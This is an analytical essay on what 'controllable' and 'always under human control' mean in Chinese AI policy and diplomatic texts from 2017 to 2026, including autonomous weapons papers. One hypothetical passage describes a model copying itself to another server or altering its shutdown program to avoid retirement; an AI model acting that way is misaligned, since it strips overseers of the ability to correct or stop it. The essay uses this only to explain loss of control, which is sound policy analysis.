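# Human control and controllability in Chinese diplomatic texts on AI, 2017 to 2026

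## What "controllable" and "under human control" can mean

Since 2017 the Chinese government has repeatedly used two phrases to describe the AI it wants. The first, "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控), goes back to that year's national AI development plan. The second is "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下), which a state committee put into ethical norms in 2021 and Chinese diplomats began using in 2022. Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, used both in a Shanghai speech in July 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026).

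"Controllable" and "under human control" can be read in two broad ways. On the loss-of-control reading, they concern loss of control (失控), which here means that an advanced AI system acts in ways its developers and operators cannot stop or correct. On the control-of-use reading, they concern ordinary regulation of how people and firms build, supply and use AI. Such rules are aimed largely at misuse, the harm people do with a system that works as they direct it. Both readings could be right at once. Which one fits a given text matters for diplomacy, because two governments can sign a sentence about human control while worrying about different things.

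### Why the exact words matter

In Chinese politics, a fixed official wording is called a *tifa* (提法), usually translated "formula". In *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Wang (2025) explains that party leaders argue about a policy in internal channels, settle on a phrase that sums up the outcome, and publish it. Officials then show their support by repeating the phrase word for word. Because everyone expects repetition, a changed word is informative. For example, party leaders used to describe the role of markets in allocating resources as "fundamental". With the reforms of 2013 they changed this to "decisive", and party outlets explained why the new adjective was more accurate.

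The party has long treated exact wording as important. *Formulae about Culture* repeats Mao Zedong's 1963 remark that with one correct formulation "the whole nation will flourish" and with one incorrect formulation it will decline. In China Media Project's *Watchwords* (2012), Qian Gang wrote that formulas carry considerable nuance and that the party always uses them deliberately.

It is easy to read too much into these wordings. Wang warns against counting how often a term occurs in a single speech, and prefers to ask where a formula came from, how widely other leaders accepted it and which major documents contain it. The AI wordings also vary more than a strict formula should. When a state expert committee issued its governance principles in June 2019, the announcement had "safe, controllable, reliable", but the principles themselves had "safe, reliable, controllable" (National Governance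 Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, *新一代人工智能治理原则*). In *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (China's Ministry of National Defense, 2023), a ministry spokesman wanted weapons to stay "forever" (永远) under human control, where the usual word is "always" (始终). Neither slip is a sound basis for a theory of Chinese policy.

A wording also weighs more in some texts than in others. According to Wang, the party gives most authority to documents that the leadership approves collectively, such as Party Congress reports and five-year plans, and under Xi it also checks regulations against Xi's speeches. Wang's ranking concerns party texts, but the same logic, nearness to the top leadership, suggests a rough order for texts on AI:

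1. Speeches by the top leader.
2. Plans from the State Council, China's cabinet, which direct the ministries.
3. Foreign ministry papers, which commit China to a position before other governments but give no orders at home.
4. Norms from expert committees. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology observed, in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), that the 2021 norms specify no enforcement and no punishments.
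5. Technical frameworks and glossaries.

Less authoritative texts tend to be more detailed. Xi discussed the control of AI in a short paragraph, while a group of scholars gave it a definition with six verbs. The less authoritative texts are therefore the natural place to look for what a set phrase means in practice, though the leader who used it may have meant something else.

### The Chinese terms and their English versions

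The character 可 means "can" and 控 means "control", so 可控 describes a thing that someone can control, without specifying who. The phrase 始终处于人类控制之下, literally "from beginning to end situated beneath human control", names the controller as 人类, humankind in general, which could cover a programmer, a user, a general or a government. 安全 means both "safe" and "secure", so Chinese drafters never have to choose between the two.

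Translators have rendered 可控 ("controllable") differently over the years. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) asked countries to improve the "security, reliability and manageability" of AI technologies. "Manageability" almost certainly means the same thing here as controllability, though it sounds weaker and more bureaucratic. CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), a glossary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, quotes China's August 2022 working paper on autonomous weapons in English as "secure, reliable, manageable". In the Chinese edition, *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024), the same passage has the familiar 安全、可靠、可控.

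China's English-language texts use both "safe" and "secure", with no clean switch from one to the other. The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (November 2022) already has "safe, reliable, controllable" in the copy kept by AGORA, an online archive of AI policy. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' paper on military AI, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), uses both words. Near the top, it says AI technologies should remain "secure, reliable, and controllable", and further down it says countries should enhance their "safety, reliability, and controllability". The Chinese-language submission has 安全 in both places.

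Xi's 2026 speech uses the same three Chinese words as before, 安全、可靠、可控, but the English version translates them as "safe, secure and controllable". A reader who compares only the English versions would conclude that Beijing had dropped reliability and added security.

| Chinese | Literal sense | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 安全、可靠、可控 | safe or secure, dependable, open to control | "secure, reliable, manageable" (2022); "secure, reliable, and controllable" (2025); "safe, secure and controllable" (2026) |
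| 安全可控 | safe or secure, and open to control | "secure and controllable" (2026) |
| 始终处于人类控制之下 | from beginning to end beneath human control | "always under human control" (2026) |
| 失控 | lose control | "technological runaway" (March 2026); "loss of control" (July 2026) |
| 滥用恶用 | excessive use, evil use | "abuses and malicious use" (2026) |
| 内生和衍生风险 | risks born inside, and risks derived | "inherent and secondary risks" (2026) |

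### Four kinds of control

An AI researcher would probably take "controllable" to mean that people can control a system's behaviour. The CISS group's glossary treats controllability (可控性) and "human control" as synonyms, meaning that people can "direct, supervise, evaluate, intervene, suspend or terminate" what an AI system does. The entry also requires human judgement at every stage from research to use, compliance with ethical and legal standards, and a human who bears final responsibility. It cites the foreign ministry's papers of 2021 and 2022, so the definition has some official basis, but the group's members are scholars, several with careers at military universities, and their glossary is not binding.

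Control can also apply to how people use AI, rather than to how the AI behaves. The National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence (2021) devoted a chapter of its ethical norms to users. The committee encourages them to use AI in good faith (Article 18), tells them to avoid misuse and abuse, including harm they did not intend (Article 19), and forbids them to use AI for illegal activities or to endanger national security, public safety or safety in production (Article 20). The AI may be working perfectly in all of these cases. In the same document, just before the chapter on users, the committee also covers control over the AI's behaviour, asking suppliers to monitor AI systems, guard against systemic failures and be ready to help others intervene in those systems.

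"Control" can also mean the state's control over technology and information, that is, over who owns the technology, who may inspect it, and what content passes through it. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of comments on the 2026 speech, that "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

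Commanders' control over weapons depends on both the machines and the chain of command. In its 2021 paper on military AI, the foreign ministry called for weapon systems to be under human control and for people to be able to suspend them at any time. The CISS glossary defines "command and control" as commanders' use of orders, plans and technical systems to deploy, supervise and restrain their troops. If a drone does what its operator directs but the operator is disobeying a general, the drone's behaviour is under control but command has failed. The CISS group adds that "meaningful human control" is a scholars' phrase, not an official military term, and takes it to mean human confirmation at critical points, such as before a strike.

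Military usage also shows that even 失控 has to be read in context. In March 2026 a reporter asked the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin about the American armed forces' use of AI. Tencent News' bilingual text, *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, has a headline about avoiding "technological runaway". Jiang objected to letting algorithms hold power over life and death, which comes close to the strict definition of loss of control. But he objected just as much to states using AI as a tool to violate other countries' sovereignty, in which case the state still controls its AI.

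### One chatbot, two failures

Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot to write messages that imitate a bank, and it does. The company running the chatbot still controls the system's behaviour, because the chatbot followed instructions and the company can read the logs, retrain the model or switch it off. But control over use has failed, because a person has used the chatbot for crime. The natural remedies are identity checks, penalties for the fraudster, and a duty on the company to make its model refuse such requests.

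Now suppose that every user is honest and the company decides to retire the model. If the model copies itself to another server, or alters the program that would shut it down, and the engineers cannot undo what it has done, they have lost control in the strict sense. Rules about users would not have prevented this, but testing before release, monitoring, and a shutdown mechanism out of the model's reach might have helped.

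The cases are often confused because technical work on a system's behaviour can also be a way to control its use, as when developers train a model to refuse fraudsters. A government can therefore demand a lot of technical safety work while worrying only about how people use AI, so a mention of technical safeguards in a Chinese text does not by itself support the loss-of-control reading.

State control over technology is also different. Either failure could still happen even if a regulator held the source code of both chatbots and had licensed both companies.

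### "Secure and controllable" before AI

Chinese regulators used the shorter wording, 安全可控 ("secure and controllable"), in rules for banking technology three years before the 2017 AI plan. According to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, the China Banking Regulatory Commission and three other departments issued opinions on such technology on 3 September 2014, and detailed guidelines followed on 26 December. Each bank was to increase its share of secure and controllable products by at least 15 percent a year, to a minimum of 75 percent by 2019.

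According to Mondaq's *China Banking IT Regulation Tightened Up*, the regulators required that, for certain products, Chinese citizens or institutions own or control the intellectual property, suppliers file source code with the commission, and the supply chain be "controllable". The lawyers took this last requirement as a likely push towards local vendors. Akin Gump's *USTR Report Highlights Trade Concerns with China's Banking Opinions* (2015) reports that the US trade representative's office read the rules in much the same way and added that suppliers would apparently need service centres and research in China.

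The guidelines were a response to fears of foreign spying. iTnews' *China suspends invasive cyber security rules* describes them as part of a series of policies introduced about 18 months after Edward Snowden disclosed that American agencies had planted code in exported technology. Foreign companies objected, and the authorities suspended the guidelines in April 2015. According to USITO's *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended*, an official of China's cyberspace regulator told trade associations that parts of the guidelines did not fit national principles, but insisted that the banking regulator would still have to improve security.

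The wording went into law within three months. Article 25 of the National Security Law of 1 July 2015 commits the state to achieving the 安全可控 of core network and information technologies, critical infrastructure, and information systems and data in important fields (National People's Congress Standing Committee, *中华人民共和国国家安全法*, 2015). DigiChina's unofficial English version, *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), translates the term as "security and controllability". The same article also covers hacking, the theft of secrets and the spread of "unlawful or harmful information", so it addresses control over technology and control over content in a single paragraph. Bodeen (2015), reporting on the day it passed, noted that the law gave no details on how China would reach these goals.

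Article 24, one article earlier, uses a related term, 自主可控 ("independently controllable"), for strategic high technology. English translations vary. DigiChina has "indigenous, controllable", and China Daily's *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015) has "independent and controllable". The law firm Covington preferred "autonomous and controllable", and reports in *China Passes New National Security Law* (2015) that an earlier draft required the technology to consist of "self-owned intellectual property". The drafters replaced this ownership requirement with a vaguer term, but the concern is still independence from foreign suppliers.

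On paper, 自主可控 is about where technology comes from and 安全可控 is about the condition it is in. The bank rules had already blurred that distinction by including Chinese intellectual property in their criteria for "secure and controllable". Translators can also misread 自主, which refers to the country's autonomy in 自主可控 but to the weapon's in 自主武器 ("autonomous weapons"). In the CISS glossary, 自主控制 ("autonomous control") describes a system that acts with no human intervention.

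The 2014 and 2015 texts are concerned with keeping suppliers, spies, hackers and publishers of forbidden content in check. None of them concerns a machine that acts against its operators. We therefore can't assume that "controllable" in a later AI text means control over the system's behaviour, although the word may well mean something for a learning system that it did not mean for a bank's servers. The supply meaning did carry over to AI. *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究* (Liu, Yang and Gao, 2021), an article on the ethical supervision of AI, appeared under the heading of a research project on AI security and "independently controllable" development.

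### Four questions for any text

The words alone leave open who controls what, by what means, and which failure the author fears. Readers have to look to the surrounding sentences for this, and four of the texts above give quite different answers.

| Text | Who controls | What | Failure feared | Means named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank technology rules, 2014 | Regulator and banks | Hardware, software and their suppliers | Insecure or foreign-dependent systems | Source code filing, Chinese-owned intellectual property, quotas |
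| National Security Law, Article 25 | The state | Core technology, infrastructure, data, online content | Attacks, theft of secrets, harmful information | Research, network management, legal sanctions |
| Ethical norms, Articles 18 to 20 | Users themselves | Their own use of AI | Misuse, abuse, crime | Prohibitions, without stated penalties |
| CISS definition, 2024 | People who develop, deploy and use AI | The system's behaviour | Breach of ethical, legal or safety standards | Intervention, suspension, termination, accountability |

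The last column is usually the most informative, because each means suits only some failures. Filing source code with a regulator is a sensible measure against a hidden back door but does little about a model that resists shutdown. "Monitoring" and "emergency response" are less informative because they would suit a wave of fraud as well as a runaway system, so readers have to rely on the stated failure to tell which is meant. Many diplomatic texts name no means. Readers can answer only the first question from a bare call for AI to stay "always under human control", and the answer is "humans".

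## 2017 to 2019: "safe, reliable and controllable" in the development plan and governance principles

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan is mainly a plan for growth. The State Council completed it on 8 July 2017 and published it on 20 July. It set the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Early in the plan, at the end of a paragraph about the uncertainties of AI, the State Council promises to "minimize risk, and ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017).

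### The risks behind the 2017 wording

Two sentences earlier, the State Council says that AI might change the structure of employment, disrupt law and social ethics, violate personal privacy, and challenge the norms of international relations. The translation has "legal and social theories" for the second item, but the Chinese text has 伦理 ("ethics"), which is easy to misread as 理论 ("theory"). The State Council adds that these problems could affect government administration, economic security, social stability and global governance.

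The list ends with "and other problems", so it is open-ended, but none of the four risks it names requires an AI system to act against instructions. For example, a bank that replaces its clerks with software changes the structure of employment even if it keeps full control of the software.

The grammar supports this reading. In 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控发展, the last word is 发展 ("development"), and the three adjectives describe it. The State Council therefore wants to keep the development of AI controllable, meaning how the technology advances and spreads. Governments control that with laws, funding and licences. The wording does not rule out a concern with runaway systems, because an industry whose products escaped their operators would hardly be developing controllably, but nothing else in the paragraph suggests that the drafters had this in mind.

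The plan's translators read the formula similarly. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, connected it with risks to governance, economic security and social stability, and gave job losses as an example of the harm the government hoped to limit.

### Other passages on control in the plan

The shorter wording, "secure and controllable", which regulators had already used for bank technology, appears twice in the plan. In the part on overall deployment, the State Council wants China to lead in theory, occupy the "commanding heights" of technology, and keep applications secure and controllable (应用上安全可控). It mentions control here only for applications, not for theory or technology.

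The second instance is in a late section on safety supervision, where the State Council wants to keep AI's development within a secure and controllable range. In the same sentence, it lists the effects on employment as a near-term concern and the effects on social ethics as a long-term one. If the State Council had considered AI escaping human control a distant but serious danger, this would have been the obvious place to mention it.

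A third passage uses a different word, 管控, in its goal for China to have "AI security assessment and control capabilities" (安全评估和管控能力) by 2025. The term combines "manage" with "control", and Chinese officials use it for what an authority does to a sector or an activity. Unlike 可控, which describes the thing under control, 管控能力 is something the controller has, so the 2025 goal is to build up the ability of regulators, and perhaps companies, to supervise AI.

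The late sections also describe the means, in more detail than most of the later diplomatic texts. In the section on laws and ethics, the State Council calls for:

- research on civil and criminal liability, privacy, property and information security;
- a system for tracing harm and holding people accountable;
- safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots, where practical use was furthest along;
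- a code of conduct for the people who design AI products;
- an ethical framework for collaboration between people and machines;
- solutions for emergencies in "complex AI scenarios".

The section on supervision adds a two-tier system in which the authorities hold designers accountable and supervise applications. The system covers every stage from the design of an algorithm to its use. The State Council wants stronger penalties for data abuse, privacy violations and unethical conduct. It also asks for research on how AI affects national security and state secrets, and for an early warning mechanism.

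Most of this is control over people and firms, except for the testing. The State Council wants evaluators to examine the complexity, risk, uncertainty and explainability of AI systems, using a shared test platform and systematic indicators. It also wants safety certification for AI products. These tests deal with how a system behaves, whoever is using it, but the State Council doesn't say which kind of failure evaluators should look for.

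The plan also treats AI as an instrument of control. The State Council expects AI to help the authorities promptly detect changes in "group cognition" and psychology, a role it considers irreplaceable for maintaining social stability. It also wants intelligent systems for public-safety monitoring, early warning and control. The State Council thus sees AI as both a possible threat to social stability and a means of securing it, which makes it easier to understand why a government so keen on the technology would also insist that its development be controllable.

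### AI that exceeds people or acts on its own

In its plan, the State Council treats AI that surpasses human abilities as a research goal. Under basic theory, it hopes for "hybrid enhanced intelligence", a combination of human and machine abilities, whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". It also wants machines with "superhuman sensing". The plan aims for breakthroughs by 2025 in AI that can learn autonomously, and it includes a research programme on unmanned vehicles, ships and aircraft that steer themselves. None of these passages includes a warning or safeguard specific to very capable systems.

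One entry in a box of research topics contains the Chinese string 通用人工智能, now the standard term for artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). The entry may refer to mathematical models of such AI. It may equally refer to general-purpose mathematical models for AI of any kind, which is closer to DigiChina's translation, "common AI data models". On either reading, the entry is listed as a research topic, with no mention of risk.

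The plan's closest reference to a fear of machines turning on people is a single phrase in the section on laws and ethics. The State Council wants more research on "major international common problems such as robot alienation and safety supervision". The Chinese word for "alienation", 异化, is the usual translation of Marx's term for the process by which the things people make come to dominate them. More loosely, it can mean that something has changed into the opposite of what it should be. Either sense could describe robots that slip out of their makers' control, or a society in which people grow estranged from their work or each other because robots do so much.

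The State Council does not define "robot alienation" and asks only for study and international cooperation. Creemers and colleagues caution that the plan clearly includes some phrases to satisfy parts of a bureaucracy that needed consensus, rather than to affect policy. "Robot alienation" may be one of them. It is still the plan's best evidence for the loss-of-control reading, but it appears in a different chapter, far from "safe, reliable and controllable".

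### Xi's endorsement in October 2018

The Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior party leaders, held a study session on AI on 31 October 2018. Gao Wen, a Peking University computer scientist who sat on an advisory committee for the 2017 plan, gave the lecture. According to the official news agency's report, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), Xi spoke after the lecture and called for analysing and preventing potential risks, protecting the people's interests and national security, and ensuring "that AI is secure, reliable, and controllable".

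This version of the formula omits the noun "development", so AI itself is what should be controllable. The omission may not be significant, since the report summarises a speech, "development" appears in the same sentence in connection with risks, and people shorten phrases as they become familiar. But the 2019 principles and later diplomatic statements followed the shorter version, which is more open to a technical interpretation than the original.

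Xi did not name a specific risk. His sentence follows a list of public uses for AI, including government services, smart cities and public security, and precedes a call for research on legal, ethical and social issues. The agenda is roughly the State Council's from 2017, except that national security now appears in the same sentence as "safe, reliable and controllable".

Xi also raised independence from foreign technology in another part of the speech, where he said that China must keep critical and core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". Since he had a separate phrase for that concern, "controllable" was probably not his main way of expressing it here, even though the word had this association in the rules for banks.

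The session mattered mostly because of who was speaking. DigiChina's introduction cites the scholar Yiyi Lu, who has described such sessions as a way for leaders to signal to lower officials and build consensus. After October 2018, an official drafting an AI document on any subject had good reason to include the three words.

Senior politicians heard about AI risk in another lecture that autumn, which Tan Tieniu, deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave to the standing committee of China's legislature. The translation of Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, includes "loss of control over security" in a list of possible social problems. The phrase gives little support to the loss-of-control reading, because it belongs to a series about social disorder that continues with the loss of legal precision, moral standards,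 ethical order and privacy. Tan then gives the examples of legal status for robots, copyright, discrimination, driverless cars and brain-computer interfaces.

Tan listed the belief that robots will rule the world within 30 years, with people as their slaves, among "misconceptions" that could harm the development of AI. He said general AI was still at a starting stage. Yet he also spoke of a mechanism to safeguard AI's "secure, controllable, and reliable development", which is almost the State Council's wording. So a leading Chinese scientist could use the formula in front of legislators while dismissing the most dramatic danger that foreign readers might think it refers to.

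### The governance principles of June 2019

The office responsible for carrying out the 2017 plan set up the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence. The committee invited suggestions online and consulted experts before publishing eight principles on 17 June 2019. The principles have no legal force. Xue Lan, the committee's head, said in an interview a year later that AI companies had based internal policies on them, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee’s Head Says*.

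In the preamble, the committee lists ensuring that AI is safe, reliable and controllable among several purposes. The fifth principle, headed 安全可控, is the first in this line of texts to describe what a controllable AI system should be like. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) translates the heading as "Secure/safe and controllable". The committee asks for AI systems to become steadily more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and "gradually" to become auditable, supervisable, traceable and trustworthy.

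The committee does not define these qualities, but their usual meanings are fairly settled. A system is transparent if outsiders can find out how it was built and what it does, and explainable if people can understand why it produced a particular result. It is auditable if auditors have the records and access they need to check it against a standard, and traceable if investigators can follow a decision back to its data, design and the people responsible after an accident. The committee also wants systems to be robust, so that they keep working in unfamiliar conditions, and resistant to interference, which includes noise and deliberate attack.

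The principle is somewhat circular because the committee includes "controllability" in its list of what a controllable system should have. The other items are mostly ways for people to see what a system is doing, which makes it easier to stop the system but does not stop it. For example, if a trading program starts selling everything its owner holds, a perfect record of its reasoning will not halt the sales. The committee does not mention human override, suspension or shutdown, all of which Chinese scholars included in their definition of controllability five years later.

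Even so, the fifth principle concerns the behaviour of AI systems. The committee covers harmful use in the first principle, under which people should avoid misuse and never abuse AI or use it maliciously, and in the sixth, which is meant to prevent its use for illegal activities. The control-of-use reading therefore does not fully explain "controllable" in 2019. The word now referred partly to engineering, but the committee was asking for protection against ordinary engineering failures such as opacity, fragility and outside interference.

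The fifth principle ends by repeating the plan's 2025 goal word for word, 安全评估和管控能力. English readers can easily miss the repetition because DigiChina translated 管控能力 as "control capabilities" in 2017 and "management capabilities" in 2019. The English version of the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on *China Daily*'s government site uses "control".

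| Text | Wording | What should be controllable | Concern stated alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan, opening survey | 安全、可靠、可控发展 | AI's development | Jobs, law and ethics, privacy, international norms |
| 2017 plan, overall deployment | 安全可控 | Applications | None |
| 2017 plan, safety supervision | 安全可控范围内 | AI's development | Jobs soon, social ethics later |
| Xi at the Politburo, 2018 | "secure, reliable, and controllable" | AI | The people's interests, national security |
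| 2019 principles, preamble | 安全可靠可控 | AI | None |
| 2019 principles, fifth principle | 安全可控 | AI systems | Interference, implicitly opacity and unreliability |

### The clause on more advanced AI

The eighth principle, on "agile governance", ends with a sentence that has no counterpart in the 2017 plan. In it, the committee calls for continuing research and foresight on 未来更高级人工智能的潜在风险, literally "the potential risks of future, more advanced AI", to ensure that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity. DigiChina translates the phrase as "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI", which could describe gradual progress in existing products. The *China Daily* version, "higher level of AI in the future", is clumsier but closer to the Chinese. In the Chinese, "future" describes the AI and not the risks, so the committee was thinking about systems that did not yet exist.

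This clause supports the loss-of-control reading. By mid-2019, an expert body under the science ministry had decided that future AI might bring risks of its own and that China should study them in advance. The preamble can also be read as linking the clause to the formula, because in it the committee tells everyone involved in AI to follow all eight principles to make AI safe, reliable and controllable, among other aims. On that view, research on advanced AI is part of what "controllable" requires.

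But the same reasoning makes everything in the document part of the meaning of "controllable", including environmental protection and the avoidance of data monopolies. The preamble also lists sustainable development and a shared future for humanity among its purposes, so a given principle may serve any of them. The committee put the sentence on advanced AI in a different principle from the one specifically about controllability, and it did not say what the risks were. More advanced AI might escape control, but it might also put more people out of work or make fraud easier, and research and foresight would be a sensible response to all of these.

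Other evidence from 2019 suggests that very advanced AI still seemed remote to people close to Chinese diplomacy. At a forum in Beijing that November, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, said everyone knew humanity was still a long way from "super" AI, but that AI already surpassed people in some specific fields and the range of those fields was growing fast. This view fits the eighth principle well, since someone who holds it would want research on advanced systems to begin but wouldn't expect existing rules to control them.

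The formula most likely began as a general promise to manage the risks of a technology that the government was promoting hard. The State Council's list of risks, its ranking of near-term and long-term concerns, and Xi's emphasis on national security all support this, and Tan's lecture shows that the wording was compatible with scepticism about machine takeover. By 2019 the formula also had a technical meaning, and the committee had put the risks of future AI on its agenda as a separate matter. "Robot alienation" in 2017 and "more advanced AI" in 2019 show that Chinese officials and their advisers were considering such risks early on, but neither phrase establishes that this was what they meant by "controllable".

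### From domestic policy to diplomacy

China's diplomats seem to have adopted the formula late. It may first appear in the paper on military AI that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in December 2021, more than four years after the plan, if "manageability" counts as a match. The next possible case is the August 2022 working paper on autonomous weapons.

"Controllable" had appeared in diplomatic English by 16 November 2022, when Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, presented the position paper on ethical governance in Geneva. He was speaking to the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. According to Xinhua (2022), he told them that China considered it important to ensure that AI is "safe, reliable, controllable" and better able to support sustainable development.

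## 2018 to 2026: human control of weapons in China's UN papers

The states Li Song addressed in Geneva had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Governments adopted the convention in 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, describes it as a framework with five protocols, one of them on blinding lasers. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention has 128 member states, which decide by consensus. Any one of them can therefore block a new protocol.

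The UN describes the weapons under discussion as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. In 2016, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set up a group of governmental experts to consider whether such weapons need a separate protocol. A protocol has to specify which weapons it covers, and this has led Chinese diplomats to define "human control" more exactly in these talks than anywhere else.

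### The 2018 position paper

China submitted its first position paper to the expert group in December 2016. According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, the paper supported a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons, similar to the one on blinding lasers. The second position paper, of April 2018, did not express support for one. It defined lethal autonomous weapons by five required features, including being impossible to stop. China reused these features four years later.

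On 13 April 2018, a few days after releasing the second paper, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted a new protocol after all, "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) reports that the delegation stressed the word "use". Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018), an account of the 84-country meeting written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, also records that China's proposal did not extend to development or production. Also on 13 April, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

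The contest was compatible with the proposal, even though it looks hypocritical. A ban on use would let a country keep building and testing such weapons. The protocol on blinding lasers, which China took as its model in 2016, also bans only use and transfer, not development. A swarm that its operators could call back would also have fallen outside China's definition of the weapons to be banned.

### Human control in the December 2021 paper

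Li Song presented China's next major paper to the convention's review conference on 13 December 2021. CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021) calls it the country's first position paper on regulating the military use of AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs arranged the paper's advice under eight headings and put the sentence on human control under "technological security", just before a sentence about protecting data. It dealt with "misuse and malicious use" of weapons under a different heading, law and ethics.

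This arrangement suggests that the drafters saw human control as a property that engineers build into a weapon, and misuse as the conduct of soldiers and governments. It is better evidence than anything in the 2017 plan that human control meant controlling the machine's behaviour. However, the ministry didn't describe the failure it had in mind, and the introduction mentions only "unforeseeable security challenges" and possible "disasters".

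Under this sentence, weapon systems "must be under human control", but countries need only make "efforts" to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. A country that tried and failed to keep a radio link to its drones would arguably have complied with the second requirement. The ministry also wanted "necessary" interaction between people and machines throughout a weapon's life, taking account of the combat environment, which leaves each military to decide how much is necessary.

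The Next Web (2021) correctly objected that the paper did not mention restricting machines that choose and fire on targets autonomously. The ministry's requirement for human control did not explicitly rule out such machines, because the ministry never said that a person must select the target or approve the shot. Seven months later, China made clear that it did not require a person to do either.

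### The July 2022 working paper

The most exact definition is in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), written for the expert group's July session. The CISS glossary dates what is evidently the same paper to August. In the unofficial English translation, China (2022) first limits its subject to platforms that carry a lethal payload and can kill autonomously. This excludes a reconnaissance drone, however independently it flies, because its autonomy is not used to kill.

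The "killing chain" is the sequence of observation, orientation, decision and action that leads to a strike. China then argues that autonomy at some links of this chain does not necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate, so a general ban would go too far. It proposes instead that countries prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulate acceptable ones.

Unacceptable weapons have five basic features. For each feature, the right-hand column of this table gives an example of a design choice that would remove it.

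| Feature | China's explanation | Design choice that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive charge, or other means, to kill | A payload that only jams electronics |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | An operator who confirms one step |
| Impossibility of termination | No way to end the operation once it has started | A working abort command |
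| Indiscriminate killing | Kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | Software that attacks only tanks |
| Evolution | Learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | Software that engineers freeze before launch |

For weapons with all five features, China suggests that countries work towards a legal instrument on the model of the blinding laser protocol. This is the same model as in 2016, but for a much smaller class of weapons. In the paper, China also asks for more specific criteria for "autonomy" and "evolution", since the technology is still developing.

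In the paper, China says acceptable weapons "could have a high degree of autonomy, but are always under human control". China explains that this means people can use the weapons in a "secure, credible, reliable and manageable manner" and can suspend them at any time, and that the weapons comply with the basic principles of the laws of war. It names three of these principles: distinction (telling fighters from civilians), proportionality (not causing civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain) and precaution (taking feasible steps to spare civilians).

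This passage combines the two official wordings, using a version of the older formula to help explain the newer one. It is also an early use of the newer formula in Chinese diplomacy, four months before the paper on AI ethics. Most Chinese texts do not specify how much a machine may do by itself while remaining under human control. The 2022 paper allows it to do nearly everything, provided that people can stop it and that it fights lawfully.

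### Weapons with four of the five features

China proposes to ban only weapons with all five features, so a weapon with four would fall outside the ban. An anti-personnel landmine has four: it is lethal, nobody controls it once it is laid, nobody can call it off, and it kills civilians as readily as soldiers. It lacks the fifth because it does not learn. China could fairly reply that a mine is automatic rather than autonomous, a distinction it wants the experts to draw, and that the convention already has a protocol on mines.

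That reply would not work for a more modern example, such as a drone with no radio receiver whose software recognises human beings and attacks every one it finds until it runs out of ammunition. If the engineers froze the software before launch, the drone could not evolve, so the proposed ban would not cover it. Adding a learning system would bring the drone under the ban but make little difference to the people it attacks.

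The drone would not be acceptable to China either, because nobody can suspend it and it does not distinguish between fighters and civilians. Some weapons therefore fall into neither of China's two categories. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), writes that a weapon that lacks even one of the five features can include autonomy as long as there is "appropriate" human involvement. This is accurate about the ban but a little unfair to the rest of China's paper, which sets stricter conditions for acceptable weapons. However, those conditions have no international force, since China wants each country to choose its own measures according to its "national situation".

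China says that the features of unacceptable weapons include "but [are] not limited to" the five. The ban would become narrower if later negotiators added a sixth feature and still required all of them, but it could become wider if the phrase means that other kinds of weapon might also be unacceptable. The paper leaves this unclear, but China proposes to prohibit only weapons with all five features.

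The fourth feature also limits what a ban could achieve. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so using a weapon that killed regardless of its target would already be illegal. A ban would therefore add little to what commanders are already forbidden to do, though it might still help by stating the rule plainly or by stopping such weapons earlier, for instance in development.

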